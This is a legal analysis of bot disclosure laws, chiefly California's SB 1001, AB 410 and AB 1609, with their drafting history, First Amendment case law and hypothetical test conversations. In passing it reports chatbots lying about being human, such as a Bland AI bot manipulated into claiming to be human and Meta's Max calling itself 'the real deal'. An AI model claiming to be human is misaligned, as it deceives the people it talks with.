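# Bot disclosure laws: why they single out commerce and elections, and what they leave uncovered

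## What a bot disclosure law requires

A bot disclosure law requires whoever runs a bot to tell people that they are not dealing with a human. This obligation is a disclosure duty. A bot here is any automated account or program that communicates with people, such as the chat window on a shop's website, a synthetic voice on the phone, or a forum account that posts automatically.

California passed the first bot disclosure law in the United States, SB 1001, in 2018. It applies only where someone uses a bot to win a sale or a vote. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in one year, though not all of them concern disclosure. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, which are conversational AI products meant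 for a personal or emotional relationship with the user. The European Union's disclosure duty, in Article 50 of its AI Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Bot disclosure laws require bots to identify themselves, but they differ widely in the situations they cover. A bot that must identify itself in one conversation can lawfully pass for a person in another, often because of how a law defines its terms.

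### Where the idea came from

An early proposal came from Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who called in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015) for a law to stop AI systems from passing as human. The name honours Alan Turing, whose test of machine intelligence depends on a computer passing as human. The red flag comes from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh did not defend the Act as it stood, since it restricted vehicles more than safety required and the railways profited from it. He wanted to keep the principle that the public deserves a warning while it gets used to a new technology. Parliament dropped the rule in 1896, and Walsh thought a society accustomed to AI might repeal a Turing red flag law too.

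Walsh's proposal would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and would require each system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. This is far broader than SB 1001, because it applies whether or not the interaction involves a sale or an election. Walsh had self-driving cars in mind as much as chatbots, along with voice assistants and bots that play online poker. He also wanted bots to identify themselves to other bots. If you send a bot to negotiate for a new car, he argued, you want it to be able to distinguish the dealer's bot from a person.

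Walsh conceded that an AI posing as a person might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially in his view, might make a better carer or companion for the elderly. He offered a summary of the law's intent rather than a draft statute, and expected legislators to leave the exact definitions to the last moment so they would have something to bargain with.

The question reached a much wider public in May 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses in a human-sounding voice to book appointments. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explained that the engineers added "hmm"s and "uh"s while the software was still processing, sped up its reply to a simple hello, and sometimes slowed its reply to a complicated sentence, because an instant answer would have sounded wrong. The recorded calls went to real businesses. On telling the person who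 answered that the caller was software, Leviathan and Matias wrote that transparency was important and that Google would experiment with the right approach over the coming months.

The software developers in the audience cheered the demonstration, but the technology critic Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying", according to Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018). Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* reports that critics' main objection was that the receptionist had no idea she was speaking to a machine. Scott Huffman, an executive on the Google Assistant team, told Bloomberg he would not simply give Duplex a robotic voice because "people will probably hang up." He suggested that it might open with "I'm the Google assistant and I'm calling for a client", but a receptionist who had never heard of the product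 could easily take that for a human assistant who works at Google.

Google soon promised that Duplex would ship "with disclosure built in". In *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, Montgomery asked whether this meant telling people that an AI was calling, telling them that it might be recording, or something else. Google declined to elaborate.

Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 1001 on 28 September 2018. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri*, a law firm note discussing the new law, mentioned Duplex and suggested that SB 1001 might prompt further proposals for cases where people cannot tell whether they are talking to an AI, which it did. A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have extended the duty to bots of every purpose, but a committee held it that August, according to the status line in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). AB 1609, a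 customer service bill, became law on 28 September 2026. It requires large companies to disclose their chatbots and to offer customers a way to reach a human, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Walsh had ended his paper by imagining a similar arrangement, in which a recorded message warns callers of an AI bot and lets them press 1 for a real person.

### Neighbouring rules

Three other kinds of law deal with deception by machine, and it is easy to confuse them with a disclosure duty.

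Content labelling means marking a text, image, sound or video as AI-made. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) distinguishes this from telling people that they are interacting with AI, and either can happen without the other. By 2015, Walsh noted, a computer program was writing most of the Associated Press's reports on US corporate earnings. A reader might like a label on such a report, but is not interacting with AI by reading it. A chatbot can also introduce itself as a machine and then write a letter that its user sends under his own name. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, counts four distinct obligations in Article 50, only one of which is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

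A ban on impersonation protects a particular person's identity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 410* (2025), describes Liv, a bot that Meta released on Facebook and that presented itself as a Black queer mother of two. Liv did not imitate a real person, so no one was impersonated, but a user could still have believed that a woman was typing. Meta also announced that influencers would be able to create AI versions of themselves to talk to their followers, with clear and persistent disclosures. Those bots would imitate real people, but with their consent and without hiding that they are machines.

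California's general fraud and consumer law prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising, whoever commits them. A shop that lies about its shoes breaks those rules whether a salesman or a bot tells the lie, even if the bot discloses that it is a bot. A pure disclosure duty, by contrast, applies even if everything the bot says about the shoes is true. SB 1001 is not a pure disclosure duty, because a violation requires deception about the content of the message as well as about the bot's identity.

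### Six questions

Whether a disclosure law covers a given conversation depends on six things: which systems count, who must be on the other side, what triggers disclosure, what state of mind the law requires, what notice is enough, and who can enforce it. A law that is broad on five of these can still leave the conversation uncovered because of the sixth.

SB 1001 covers only accounts that are wholly or substantially automated. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, warned that a customer service chat might not meet that definition if software handles the opening questions and an employee then takes over. Other laws define the system by its behaviour. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover bots that simulate human conversation, as Tobey and colleagues report, while most of the other companion laws cover systems that have human-like features and sustain a relationship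 across sessions.

Many laws also contain a reasonable-person test, under which the operator must disclose a bot only if an ordinary person could take it for a human. AB 410's author accepted one so that the bill would not cover cartoon characters in video games. The amended AB 410 applied if a reasonable person "could believe" that the bot was human, while California's companion chatbot law applies if a reasonable person "would be misled". A bot that fools some reasonable people but not most probably meets the AB 410 standard but may well not meet the companion chatbot standard.

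Bot disclosure rules differ in whom they protect. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, the "person" whom SB 1001 protects can be a company or a government agency. AB 1609 protects only customers, meaning natural persons who live in California. Duplex fits badly with a rule like AB 1609's, because the bot was calling on the customer's behalf and the person it fooled was an employee at work. The European duty concerns systems intended to interact with natural persons, according to guidance from AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Walsh's proposal would also have protected other machines.

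The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into play. There are five main kinds:

- Purpose: the duty arises when someone uses a bot to bring about a particular result, such as a sale or a vote.
- Consumer dealing: the duty arises when a business uses a bot to serve its customers, whether or not the bot is trying to sell them anything.
- Product type: the duty arises because the product belongs to a regulated class, such as companion chatbots.
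- Interaction itself: the duty arises whenever a machine deals directly with a person, whatever the subject.
- Synthetic content: the duty arises when a system generates text, images, sound or video, even if nobody is conversing with it.

Whether an operator has broken the law can depend on its state of mind. SB 1001 requires an intent to mislead, and Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that this makes a violation harder to prove, since a prosecutor has to show what the operator meant as well as what the customer was told. AB 1609 requires notice whenever a reasonable customer would be misled, even if the company never considered the question. Most of the companion laws impose their stricter duties for minors only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado also requires providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, and Georgia does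 so in some cases.

A bot can keep quiet about being a machine, dodge the question when asked, or lie. A law may forbid one of these and allow the others. When Walsh asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether it was a computer, it dodged the question without quite lying, answering, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." AB 410 would have dealt with all three by requiring the bot's user to make sure that it disclosed it was a bot at first contact, answered truthfully if asked, and did not otherwise mislead. This is hard to guarantee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a customer service bot from the company Bland AI that was instructed to disclose that it was an AI but was easily manipulated into claiming to be human.

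The laws also differ on when and how the notice must be given. Some states require it at the outset, while others require reminders. California's companion chatbot law requires a reminder every three hours for users whom the operator knows to be minors, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) describes a version of the customer service bill that requires the notice to be in the same medium as the conversation, so a notice on a website would not be enough for a phone call. California's rule for automatic dialling machines is stricter than any of these. A live person must speak first, ask whether the person called consents to hear the recording, and tell them if it uses an artificial voice.

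SB 1001 does not specify an enforcer or a penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the state's attorney general to enforce it through the general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Under AB 1609, only public prosecutors can seek penalties, which are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each one after that. California's companion chatbot law lets private individuals sue. In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities are responsible for enforcement, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains. The Commission's guidelines are meant to shape how those authorities act but do not bind them, and DLA Piper notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret Article 50 authoritatively.

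### Five test conversations

Applying these laws to the same facts makes their differences easier to see. In each of the following conversations, the bot gives no sign that it is a machine.

- A bot sells a customer a pair of shoes in a chat window.
- A bot talks a subscriber out of cancelling a subscription.
- A companion chatbot pleads with its user not to log off.
- A bot argues about a public issue on a forum at a time when no vote is pending.
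- A buyer's AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks such as booking or buying for someone, bargains over a price with a seller's AI agent, and no human on either side reads the messages.

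## California's 2018 law: a duty tied to sales and votes

Of the five test conversations, the shoe sale comes closest to what SB 1001 prohibits, but an undisclosed bot there would break the law only if several conditions were all met. The Legislature added the most restrictive of these in the summer of 2018. The original bill covered all deceptive bots.

### How the bill narrowed

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced SB 1001 in February 2018 as a bill about returning wine to its seller, then replaced the whole text with a bot bill on 14 March. The California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018) documents what happened next through the bill's versions and committee analyses.

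One of the two kinds of abuse that prompted the bill was the use of automated accounts in the 2016 presidential election. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) cites an Oxford University study of about 19.4 million Twitter posts, which found that highly automated accounts produced close to 18 percent of the Twitter traffic about the election. Other committees noted that the US Justice Department had just charged 13 Russians and three companies with creating fake profiles to post divisive comments and using bots to like and share them.

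The other was the trade in fake followers. A New York Times investigation had described Devumi, a company that had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers to celebrities, businesses and others who wanted to look popular. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names and pictures of real people.

The March text made it unlawful to use a bot online with intent to mislead people in California and without disclosing that it was not a person. It did not mention sales or elections. It also required platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors to let users report suspected bots, decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each one, and send regular reports to the attorney general.

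Business groups called these burdens onerous and said they would not stop bad actors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, expected trolls to report accounts they wanted to silence, and said a platform with 72 hours to decide would find it easier to remove an account than to investigate it (EFF 2018). EFF thought labels would not solve the problem, because readers may ignore a person wrongly labelled a bot. In a second letter, EFF added that platforms guess at automation from signs such as keystroke timing, and could mistake a disabled person using speech-to-text software for a bot.

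The Legislature then amended the bill four times:

- On 26 April, "bot" came to mean an online account that was either automated or designed to mimic a person's account. The bill now presumed an intent to mislead unless the bot's user disclosed it. Businesses gained an exemption for customers who had opted in to automated messages.
- On 25 May, the presumption turned around, so that disclosure counted as evidence of good faith but silence no longer counted as evidence of bad faith. One change made the bill broader: the 50-million threshold disappeared, which extended the platform duties to sites of any size.
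- On 21 June, the conditions about deceptive content and about sales and votes came in. The platform duties and the opt-in exemption went out.
- On 24 August, the present definition of a bot came in, along with a figure of 10 million monthly visitors that has confused readers ever since.

The June amendment, which changed the bill most, used wording from the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee. The staff asked Hertzberg to choose between two premises: that speech through a bot is less trustworthy simply because it comes from a bot, or that some people use bots to mislead and disclosure helps the public filter out their messages. They noted that the bill fitted neither premise well, since it let people use bots to mislead the public about anything except the bot's identity. If Hertzberg meant the second premise, they suggested that he confine the bill to commercial and political fraud,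 which would also give it a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. The staff had proposed only to soften the platform duties, but the Legislature went further.

### The conditions, one by one

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), became sections 17940 to 17943 of the Business and Professions Code and took effect on 1 July 2019. A violation requires all of the following:

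- someone uses a bot, as the code defines it;
- the bot communicates or interacts with another person in California;
- it does so online;
- the user of the bot intends to mislead that person "about its artificial identity";
- the purpose of doing so is "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication";
- the aim is to bring about a purchase or sale, or "to influence a vote in an election".

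The law counts an automated online account as a bot if software, not a person, is behind "all or substantially all" of what it does or posts, but it gives no percentage. EFF welcomed this definition because it leaves out people who schedule tweets or set a vacation reply. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, opposed the bill because of the definition. It argued that most fraudulent accounts are probably run by people with some help from software, such as one person operating 100 accounts as a full-time job. It wanted the law to cover artificial amplification, whether by people or software. The objection seems sound for the Russian case, in which, according to the Legislature, fake profiles posted the comments and bots then spread them.

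The word "account" also makes it unclear whether the law covers a chat window on a shop's website, which is less obviously an account than a Twitter profile is. The March draft covered any machine or computer program that could pass for a person, but the April amendment replaced this with an online account. Lawyers have generally assumed that a chat window counts, though a shop could still contest this. Proskauer (2019), a law firm, told companies with a chatbot on their own website to take note of the law.

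The law applies only when the person communicating with the bot is in California, but the bot's operator can be anywhere, as Loeb & Loeb's *New California Regulations Mandate Disclosure of Bots* (2018) points out. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) adds that a business often cannot tell where a person is located, so it may have to decide whether to treat everyone as a Californian. The law also protects companies. Earlier drafts protected only natural persons, and the committee staff objected that someone could then lawfully deceive a business, for example by using a bot to make false purchases.

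"Online" means on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. Duplex's phone calls probably fall outside this.

Intent to mislead about a bot's identity may be easier to prove than it sounds. The law firm Cooley suggests it might be enough to show that a company deliberately used a bot people could reasonably mistake for a human and did not disclose that it was a bot. If courts agree, the presumption that the Legislature removed in May would return in practice.

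The condition about content is much harder to meet. The operator must hide the bot's identity in order to knowingly deceive someone about the content of its message. The law therefore doesn't cover an undisclosed bot that posts only true statements, even if many people take it for a human. Descriptions of the law often omit this condition. For example, EFF's announcement describes the law as requiring labels on all bots used to influence a purchase or a vote. The condition is also hard to apply to Devumi's business. A fake follower gives a false impression of someone's popularity, but it may never post a message, so it is unclear what "content" its operator would be deceiving anyone about.

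The last condition is that the deception must be meant to influence a sale or a vote. ABTL gives the example of a Twitter bot that posts alerts about the California Highway Patrol. Its operator could deliberately pass it off as a person without breaking the law, because it is not trying to sell anything or sway an election. The law also does not cover bots that harass people, unless they are selling something or seeking votes. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, cited bots that attacked students after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* (2018).

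However, the law can apply even if selling is not the bot's main job. Cooley warns that it could cover a customer service bot that gently encourages customers to upgrade or renew. How far "influence a vote" extends is a larger question that belongs with the election rules.

### The ten-million-visitor question

EFF wrote after the signing that SB 1001 targets only platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, and approved of the threshold because it would spare small businesses and community forums. ABTL also concluded that bots on retail websites are unaffected. If they are right, the law requires very few shops to disclose bots on their own websites.

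The text does not support them. The figure is part of the definition of "online platform". The term appears only once elsewhere, in section 17942(c), which exempts "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts. The prohibition uses the word "online", which the law defines without a minimum size. Perkins Coie reads the law the same way, connecting the figure only to the exemption.

The confusion may have come from how the bill was amended. The June version defined a bot as an automated account "on an online platform", and a platform could be any size. In August the Legislature added the 10-million figure to the definition of a platform, but in the same amendment it removed "on an online platform" from the definition of a bot. If it had made only the first change, the law would have had the threshold that EFF describes.

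The marked-up amendment printed the deleted words beside the new ones, so it was easy to misread. Consumers Union seems to have misread it, since its 30 August letter quotes a definition that combines the deleted and new words.

EFF's reading, that the law covers only giant platforms, has some support. EFF had worked with Hertzberg's office on the amendments and may have known that somebody wanted a threshold. The threshold also has very little effect where it now stands, so it is unclear why it was added. But when the Assembly's appropriations committee explained the problem in mid-August, its first example of a person fooled by a bot was a customer using a company's support system. That example doesn't fit well with a law meant only for giant platforms. A court could consider this evidence, but it would start with the words of the prohibition, which apply to a small shop's website as much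 as to Twitter.

### Disclosure as a defence

Under section 17941(a), a person who uses a bot is not liable if they disclose that it is a bot. This provides a defence but does not create a separate duty to disclose, so a shop that does not disclose its bot violates SB 1001 only if all the other conditions are met. Cooley makes the same point, but section 17941(b) could be read the opposite way because it refers to "the disclosure required by this section". That phrase comes from the March draft, in which failure to disclose was part of the offence, and it remained after the offence was changed.

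Disclosure is a defence only to SB 1001, since section 17942 keeps every other legal duty in place.

The notice must be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" people that they are dealing with a bot. Earlier drafts required a written notice to stand out from the surrounding text, a spoken one to come at the beginning, and one in a video to stay on screen for at least four seconds. They also required the notice to be clear to "all" the people the bot dealt with, and committee staff worried that a single user who overlooked it could put the operator in breach. Under the enacted wording, a reasonable design is enough even if somebody misses the notice.

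The Assembly's arts and internet committee referred businesses to the Federal Trade Commission's guidance on online advertising for more detail. It lists several factors:

- how prominent the notice is and how close it is to the claim it concerns;
- whether the reader can avoid seeing it;
- whether other parts of the page distract from it;
- whether it needs repeating;
- whether the wording is understandable.

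The guidance discourages notices that people have to scroll to find, and also pop-ups, which are easy to block.

According to ABTL, a label in an account's name or biography is probably enough. Hertzberg had a demonstration bot on Twitter whose biography began "I AM A BOT", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (2018). The name is the safer place under the FTC's criteria, because someone who sees a single post may never open the biography. In a shop's chat window, a plain notice above the first message should be enough, but a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be.

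### The shoe sale, one fact at a time

Suppose a shop's chat window introduces its bot as "Megan" and software writes every message. The bot tells a customer in Fresno that a pair of shoes is waterproof. The shop knows this is false, and chose a human name because customers are more likely to believe such claims from a person. It doesn't disclose that Megan is a bot. If the chat window counts as an account, the shop has broken the law. The table changes one fact at a time.

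| Changed fact | Does SB 1001 still apply? |
|---|---|
| An employee writes most of the messages | No. The account is not substantially automated. |
| The customer is in Nevada | No. The other person must be in California. |
| The shop is in Nevada | Yes. The operator's location does not matter. |
| The customer is a hotel buying shoes for its staff | Yes. A company counts as a person. |
| The bot makes its pitch in an ordinary phone call | Probably not. The call is not online. |
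| The website has 20,000 visitors a month | Yes, on the better reading of the text. |
| The bot appears as a talking cartoon shoe, and the shop assumes nobody will think it human | Probably not. The shop does not intend to mislead anyone about the bot's identity. |
| The shoes really are waterproof | No. The shop is not deceiving the customer about the content. |
| The bot made up the claim and the shop does not know | Probably not. The deception is not knowing. |
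| The customer already owns the shoes, and the shop is not trying to sell anything | No. There is no sale. |
| A notice above the first message states that Megan is a bot | No. Disclosure is a complete defence to SB 1001. |

The waterproof shoes example matters most because many shops have no need to lie about their products. A customer may have bought the shoes partly because the friendly Megan seemed to care, and may feel cheated on learning that she was software, but SB 1001 does not protect that customer if the product description was accurate. In a borderline case, the bot claims to have worn the same shoes all winter. That claim is false because a bot is making it, so a prosecutor could fairly argue that it deceives the customer about content as well as identity.

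In 2018 the typical sales bot followed a script, so someone at the company had usually written any false claim it made. Newer chatbots built on language models can invent product features, so a company can mislead customers without knowing it. Cooley recommends that companies test their bots, review them periodically, and keep records of this to answer an accusation of knowing deception. Those records could also be evidence against a company that found a false claim and left the bot running.

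ABTL doubted that the law would change much, since almost any violation would also be fraud or negligent misrepresentation if the customer justifiably relied on the lie. That reading of the text seems right, although SB 1001 does not require proof of reliance. The law may still have a wider effect in practice, because a business that is unsure whether its bot's sales claims are entirely accurate can remove the risk under SB 1001 by briefly disclosing that it is a bot. Cooley advises companies to do so where feasible.

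## Why the law stopped at commerce and elections

The staff of the Assembly's privacy committee advised Senator Hertzberg to confine SB 1001 to commercial and political fraud, partly because of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. A law that makes someone announce "this is a bot" compels speech, though only a few words of it, so the government has to justify it. That is easiest in selling and electioneering, where courts have accepted compelled disclosure most readily.

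### What the government can make people disclose

The leading case on advertising is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the advertisement to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a seller disclose uncontroversial facts about what it offers if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

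The government can easily pass that test. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) suggests that a bot notice would be reasonable in commerce, and compares it to the Federal Trade Commission's requirement that influencers disclose when a company is paying them. The paper also illustrates the limit of such requirements with the graphic warnings the government ordered on cigarette packets, which one federal appeals court accepted as information but another rejected as an attempt to tell people how to live. The words "I am a bot" are much closer to an ingredients list than to those warnings.

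For elections, the main precedent is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). It is famous for letting corporations spend freely on political campaigns, but eight of the nine justices also upheld a rule that election advertisements must identify who is responsible for them. The Court reasoned that voters need this information to make informed choices. A bot notice discloses less, since it doesn't name anyone.

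The government has less power over individuals who campaign anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that required a name and address on campaign literature. Ohio had fined a woman $100 under the law because some of the leaflets she handed out against a school tax did not carry her name.

On 26 June 2018, the Supreme Court held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* that both disclosure requirements in another California law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. It required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they were unlicensed. On the day of the ruling, SB 1001 cleared its second Assembly committee by 6 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018).

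The notice for unlicensed clinics is the closer parallel to a bot notice, because it made clinics disclose that they were unlicensed, much as a bot must disclose that it isn't human. It failed because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice was cumbersome. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement beside it, in as many as 13 languages. So a legislature that wants a bot law to survive should have evidence that bots are deceiving people and keep the notice short. In 2018 California had such evidence for elections and the trade in followers, and much less for anything else.

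One bot in the test conversations argues about a public issue on a forum. It isn't selling anything, so the state could not count on *Zauderer* to justify requiring disclosure, and the argument from *Citizens United* is also weak because no vote is pending. The state would need another reason why readers must know that a machine wrote the post, and in 2018 nobody had tested one in court.

### Objections to a rule for every bot

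In its May 2018 letter, EFF treated a bot as a tool through which a person speaks. Someone who writes a program to post poems is still publishing poetry, and courts have protected computer code as expression. EFF accepted that preventing consumer or political manipulation might be a significant government interest, but it did not think this interest could justify labelling an account that posts poems or one built to mock people who will argue even with a bot.

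Lamo and Calo, whose early draft EFF cited, give the example of @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posts magical realist storylines. Part of its appeal may be that readers cannot be sure whether a person is writing them. An artist whose subject is that uncertainty has no other way to present it, whereas an advertiser who has to label a bot can still make the same pitch, through the bot or on a billboard.

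A legislature could exempt art, but then an official would have to decide what counts as art. Lamo and Calo argue that a law covering all bots would need a separate justification for every setting, a "Frankenstein's monster of government interests", and another whenever someone found a new use for bots. The art examples are real but few, and a court could protect a particular artist without striking down the whole law.

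The stronger objection is that enforcing a disclosure law can cost people their anonymity. Lamo and Calo imagine a Twitter account that keeps replying to a politician's followers with variations on the same criticism. The politician, who is up for re-election, suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor. The prosecutor can only find out whether the account needs a bot label by identifying whoever is behind it, even though the label itself would not have identified anybody. If that person is a woman typing by hand, she has lost her anonymity without breaking any law.

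A platform or a trusted third party could reduce this risk by certifying that a human runs an account without identifying the person. But Lamo and Calo point out that no bot law obliges a prosecutor to accept such a certificate, and SB 1001 has no procedure for it.

Limiting the law to sales and votes does not solve the problem, because the imagined account criticises a candidate. Fewer people can be accused of being bots, but those who argue about elections still can be, and they are the speakers *McIntyre* protects most strongly. The risk has also grown. In 2019 Lamo and Calo thought that a suspected person could usually prove she was human by holding a conversation, but chatbots now do that easily. *Bots* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 410, cites a study in which most of about 1,000 participants could not tell a bot's social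 media posts from a person's. This difficulty makes disclosure more useful, but it also makes a false accusation harder to rebut.

EFF's side also worries about how platforms would respond to the labels. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* notes that many platforms ban bots in their terms of service, so an honest label could get an account deleted. Lamo and Calo add that a platform might ban all bots to avoid disputes over who is human. Neither outcome would count as government censorship, but either would remove a poet's bot from the platform.

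These critics accept some disclosure requirements. The Knight essay recommends SB 1001 as a possible template for other states, and Lamo and Calo prefer laws that deal with one kind of bot at a time, each justified by a specific harm.

### The drawback of naming sales and votes

Limiting the law to commerce and elections made it harder to defend under the Constitution. The government can regulate the time, place or manner of speech fairly freely, for example by limiting the volume of a concert, as long as the rule doesn't depend on what people are saying. A state could defend a disclosure duty for all bots on this ground, but not SB 1001, which applies only to some subjects. The Supreme Court has explained that a ban on using sound trucks for political speech would depend on content even if it treated every political opinion alike.

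Lamo and Calo acknowledge this and still prefer the narrow approach. California can no longer argue that its law is neutral, but it can point to specific harms in the two areas where courts are most sympathetic. This seems worthwhile for sales, because the *Zauderer* standard is so lenient, but less clearly so for elections, since political speech gets the strongest protection. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, suggests that lawmakers widen the commercial part of the law to avoid appearing to target politics.

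It can also be hard to tell whether the law covers a particular bot. In remarks quoted by Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they're not human*, Calo asked how anyone would know that a bot was proposing a transaction or influencing an election, since bots can produce unpredictable text. He worried that people with lawful political bots would keep quiet to be safe. The Supreme Court had recently struck down Minnesota's ban on "political" clothing at polling places, largely because the word's scope was unclear. SB 1001 is more precise because it refers to a vote in an election, but a bot that discusses a candidate's favourite issue would still be a difficult case.

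### Whether a chatbot's words are anyone's speech

EFF repeated its objection in 2025, when AB 410 proposed requiring disclosure from bots used for any purpose. According to the Assembly's privacy committee, EFF's letter of concern argued that such a broad requirement served no significant interest. The committee called this debatable and gave a reply that had not been available in 2018.

The reply depends on the difference between scripted bots and language models. A scripted bot delivers messages that a person has written. Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text and often cannot predict the sentences it produces. The committee concluded that a language model's output is arguably less connected to any human's expression, and that the First Amendment may protect it less.

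The committee drew support from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm that simply carries out a person's decision about what to remove shares that person's First Amendment protection. She thought it less clear that a person has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are objectionable. The committee also quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote that AI has no more First Amendment rights than a toaster, although restricting it might still violate people's rights.

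This argument is reasonable but has weaknesses. Barrett wrote only for herself, and her example concerned removing posts, not conversation. The committee quoted an article by Eugene Volokh and colleagues to support the point that AI programs have no self to express, but that article leans towards protecting AI output because of the rights of the people who make and use it. The committee also conceded that someone could tune a model so closely to his own views that its output would express them on his behalf.

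Another difficulty is that AB 410 placed the duty to disclose on the person who uses the bot, and that person certainly has First Amendment rights. Even if the chatbot's words count as nobody's speech, the state would still be making that person attach a message to them.

The committee also pointed out that AB 410 did not restrict what a bot talked about "so long as it tells humans that it is a bot", and that courts often judge disclosure rules more leniently than restrictions. It thought that people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine in virtually any setting where they could be mistaken. EFF disagrees, and the dispute over a blanket law is largely about this point. If being fooled about who is talking is a harm in itself, the forum bot does harm even when no money or vote is at stake, but if it matters only when it leads to some further loss, the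 state has to identify that loss each time.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against a state law that made large social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech, so *Zauderer*'s lenient test did not apply, and that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. The committee cited the case only for the general principle that compelling speech is as serious as compelling silence. A bot notice is easier to defend than these reports because it states a simple fact and does not require anyone to take a position on what counts as hate speech. But the ruling suggests that a state could not rely on *Zauderer* to defend a notice requirement for bots that aren't selling anything.

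A better precedent for a broad disclosure duty may be *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), which EFF cited against the bot bill. The Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. But in a footnote, the Court said a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. Appeals for charity have full First Amendment protection, so the footnote suggests a state can sometimes make speakers disclose what they are even outside commerce.

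A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered whether chatbot output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide. The boy's mother argued that words are speech only if a person means to communicate something by them. She relied on a decision that a talking cat named Blackie had no right to free speech because it was not a person, as the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts. In May 2025 Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

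The case settled in January 2026 without resolving the question, which AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* treats as still open. EFF maintains that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of developers and users, and warns that if that output is unprotected, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. This is a serious argument against censoring chatbots, but a weaker one against requiring disclosure, because users who learn that they are talking to a bot still receive all of its output.

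### AB 410 and the wider duty

Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025. The first version dropped SB 1001's conditions about intent, sales and votes. By April, Wilson had settled on the three duties described earlier, which cover a bot's later answers as well as its first message.

Meta's chatbots show why the bill went beyond an opening notice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) quotes a WIRED test of Max, a Meta character modelled on the chef Roy Choi. When WIRED asked Max whether it was an AI, it answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!", even though Meta displayed an AI label beneath the character's picture.

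The Assembly's privacy committee narrowed the bill in April, which addressed some of EFF's points. It added the reasonable-person test and exempted bots with some human oversight. It also gave enforcement to public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation.

Another April change, which attracted less attention, redefined a bot as an account or application whose output comes substantially from generative AI. This matched the committee's constitutional theory, since it excluded scripted bots, whose words a person has written. But the new definition would have replaced the old one throughout the law. SB 1001 covers a scripted bot that lies to sell shoes, but the amended law apparently would not have.

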